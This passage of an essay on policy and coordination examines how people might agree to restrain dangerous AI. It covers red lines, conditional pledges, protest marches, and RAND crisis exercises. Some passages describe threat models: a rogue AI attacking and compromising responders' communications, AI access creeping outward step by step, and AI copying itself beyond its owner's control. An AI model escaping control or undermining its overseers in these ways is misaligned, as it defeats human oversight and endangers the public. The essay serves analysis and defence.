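Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, and the third group consisted mostly of junior ones. Nothing real depended on their choices, so the exercises can't show what a cabinet would do, but they do show how easily sensible people can disagree about a response when they disagree about the culprit. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises that RAND has since run in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members. The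 exercises may also be useful as rehearsals, because officials who have argued through an imaginary crisis have a better idea of how their colleagues will reason in a real one.

### Allies with other motives

People can also restrain an AI without thinking of it as a threat. Most opponents of data centres in 2026 gave reasons other than AI itself, but any data centre they stop from being built can't be used to run a dangerous system.

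The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers did not have to agree with them about alcohol to like the same laws, because the laws closed the legal shops.

Yandle's example suggests that a coalition can work without the first half of shared recognition, because its members needn't agree on what the threat is. A researcher who fears extinction and a neighbour who hates the noise of cooling fans can vote for the same ban. But if they need to block a road together, each still has to expect the other to turn up.

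These alliances can be uncomfortable. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes a marcher's mixed feelings about a demonstration that the campaign group PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug and several others. The marcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise fairly optimistic about AI. The marcher thinks deepfakes and job losses are serious concerns but water use is a dumb one.

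The difference in motives matters once a company offers concessions. It could satisfy the neighbours by using less water and installing quieter fans, without making the AI any less dangerous. It could also build in the next state. Allies with other interests may help to write the rules, too. Critics of Amodei's proposals have asked whether stricter regulation would restrict competition and give established AI companies more influence over standards, which would make those companies the bootleggers. Opposition on other grounds can therefore gain time, but it will probably end for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

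### Deciding in advance

American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges had set that threshold years earlier, so nobody had to decide at the time whether investors were panicking.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes some rules of this kind. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of a doubling period, and 14 days is a little over a tenth. Another rule would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

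People still have to agree on such rules, though they can do so at a calmer time. Somebody must write the rule, check whether a model has crossed the threshold, and refuse when the company asks for an exception. Anyone can look up whether the stock market has fallen 7%, but deciding whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one takes judgement, and the company that wants to use the model has most of the evidence.

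### How a child gets into the water

People can often get past a rule a little at a time. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, illustrated this in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and dips his feet in, which doesn't quite break the rule. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he wades about, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. This is usually called salami tactics, a term from Hungary, where the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi got rid of rival parties slice by slice in the late 1940s.

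An AI's access can grow gradually without anyone plotting to expand it. A company might at first keep its AI off the internet, then let it search a few approved sites, then all sites, then fill in forms, and finally run programs on other people's servers. Each step is useful and not much riskier than the one before.

Small steps also make it harder for people to resist together. Suppose that keeping control of an AI is worth 1 to each person, that joining a failed effort costs 4, as in the water strike, and that control slips away in ten equal steps. A person who could prevent the whole loss would join if she were more than 80% sure of enough support. Preventing a single step is worth only 0.1, so the bar becomes

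4 ÷ (0.1 + 4) ≈ 98%

People who would have fought the whole change will therefore accept it in ten small steps. To resist, they need a reason to treat one step as if it were all ten, and a bright line can provide one. If everyone expects people to resist at the line or not at all, giving way there means losing everything, and the bar falls back to 80%.

### Where to draw a line

People can only defend a line together if they all pick the same one. Schelling once asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11.40, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such choices focal points, and he thought limits in war often work this way. "No gas" is a simple rule, but a rule that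 allows some gas raises questions about how much, where, and under what circumstances.

Several groups now want red lines for AI. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for them and told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

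Recursive self-improvement is hard to limit because AI already helps to build AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help was much of the reason. A limit would have to specify how much help is too much, which is the "some gas" problem. OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds without numbers, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed one.

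The rule "No AI may copy itself to a computer outside its owner's control" is closer to "no gas", because a single copy breaks it. It would miss many other dangers, but if people will defend it, it may still be more useful than a more accurate rule that they would argue about.

A line can also do harm if nobody enforces it. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them, but Congress never voted on them. Instead Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and handed over a large stockpile, but it used sarin again in 2017. By then, both Obama's warning and the response to the 2013 attack were widely known.

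Agreements between governments need the same clarity. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television, but that it appeared in no written statement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the American government's new name for AI.) A Chinese general and an American general might both intend to keep the agreement but disagree about what it forbids. One might have a human approve each target, while the other might think it enough for a human to start the system.

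Other countries might not have to wait for Washington and Beijing. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union to admit to their markets only AI companies that meet common safety requirements. A company could threaten to abandon one of these markets, but would find it much harder to abandon all of them. Each government would therefore want to know that the others would keep to the requirements before it risked driving a company away.

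### A march that happens only if it is large

People can agree on a line without knowing how many others will defend it, but they can find out by publicly declaring their position. *You should come to the AI protest*, written to recruit people for a march on 11 July 2026, warns that if everyone stays home to protect their reputation, no one is left to say in public what they believe in private. Signing a statement is an easier way to declare a position. The public call discussed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* let each signer see who else had signed, but people will sign many things they wouldn't take a risk for.

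On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the pledge. The organisers would then aim to give at least a month's notice, unless an emergency had prompted the pledges. They say large marches can be very powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, tells supporters that the condition assures them their presence will count.

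Nobody has to march if too few people sign, so a pledge carries almost none of the risk that keeps households out of the water strike. Still, few people have pledged. The page had 711 pledges when its designer, Raemon, posted *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, and 1,056 by the end of May 2026, about 1% of the target. Comments under the post suggest some reasons. One reader couldn't promise to attend on an unknown date, because even with 30 days' notice they would be free on fewer than half of all days. Another agreed with the general direction but not with the page's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A third also disagreed with that claim but pledged anyway, and suspected that the wording would put others off. Raemon expects a march of this size would need a broader message.

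Readers also argued about how many marchers to aim for. One wanted to start with 10,000 people in San Francisco, and cited the 2011 protests against electoral fraud in Moscow. The reader said the first big rally there drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second drew 100,000 to 200,000, because people had seen that it was fine to come. Raemon replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and would use up favours from famous people that the organisers didn't want to ask for twice. In Granovetter's terms, the reader wants to bring people in gradually, starting with those whose thresholds are lowest, while Raemon wants them all to join at the same time.

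The condition protects people from marching almost alone, but it doesn't discourage free-riding. Once 100,000 people have pledged, any one of them can stay at home without making a visible difference. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested, as a partial remedy, that the organiser pay everyone who signed if the target isn't met. People who expect the effort to fail then have a reason to sign too.

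Conditional pledges may work better between companies, because there are fewer of them. In the earlier example, two shipping companies both automate and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. They could sign a contract to hold back that binds them only if both sign.

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

Signing can no longer hurt either company. The contract still needs an inspector, because a company that signed and secretly automated would get 4. Governments set a similar condition for the Montreal Protocol to take effect, which required ratification by at least 11 countries or blocs representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. PauseAI (2026) notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause in AI development. To make that a pledge, he would have to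 name the other companies that must stop and someone to check that they had.

### Recognising the threat and failing anyway

Even if people recognise the threat together, they may have no means of stopping it. In the second half of RAND's exercises, everyone in the room knew that a rogue AI was responsible and that the others had heard the same briefing. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. All the groups wanted a private channel to China about such threats, which would have had to be set up beforehand.

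People can also lack the knowledge to repair something they know is dangerous. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare without learning exactly what went wrong. Not knowing the cause is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make AI safe, but it matters less to someone who only wants to stop it, because people can switch off a machine they don't understand.

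Sometimes people are able to resist but lack the will to do it. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 83% of voters agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators promptly shut them down. However, the campaign behind the declaration ran the poll, and few people would oppose an off switch. In November 2026, after Meta's chief AI officer had warned about losing control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they would act. She wanted an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Trump said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

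Amodei opposes a pause even though he knows the risks of AI. He has worked on them since at least 2016 and wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from AI, believes that people can build it safely, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. More proof of the danger might not change his mind, because he already accepts that it is serious. In every RAND exercise, at least some participants reached a similar position within two hours. They argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks like the one in the exercise, and wanted plans for developing it rapidly.
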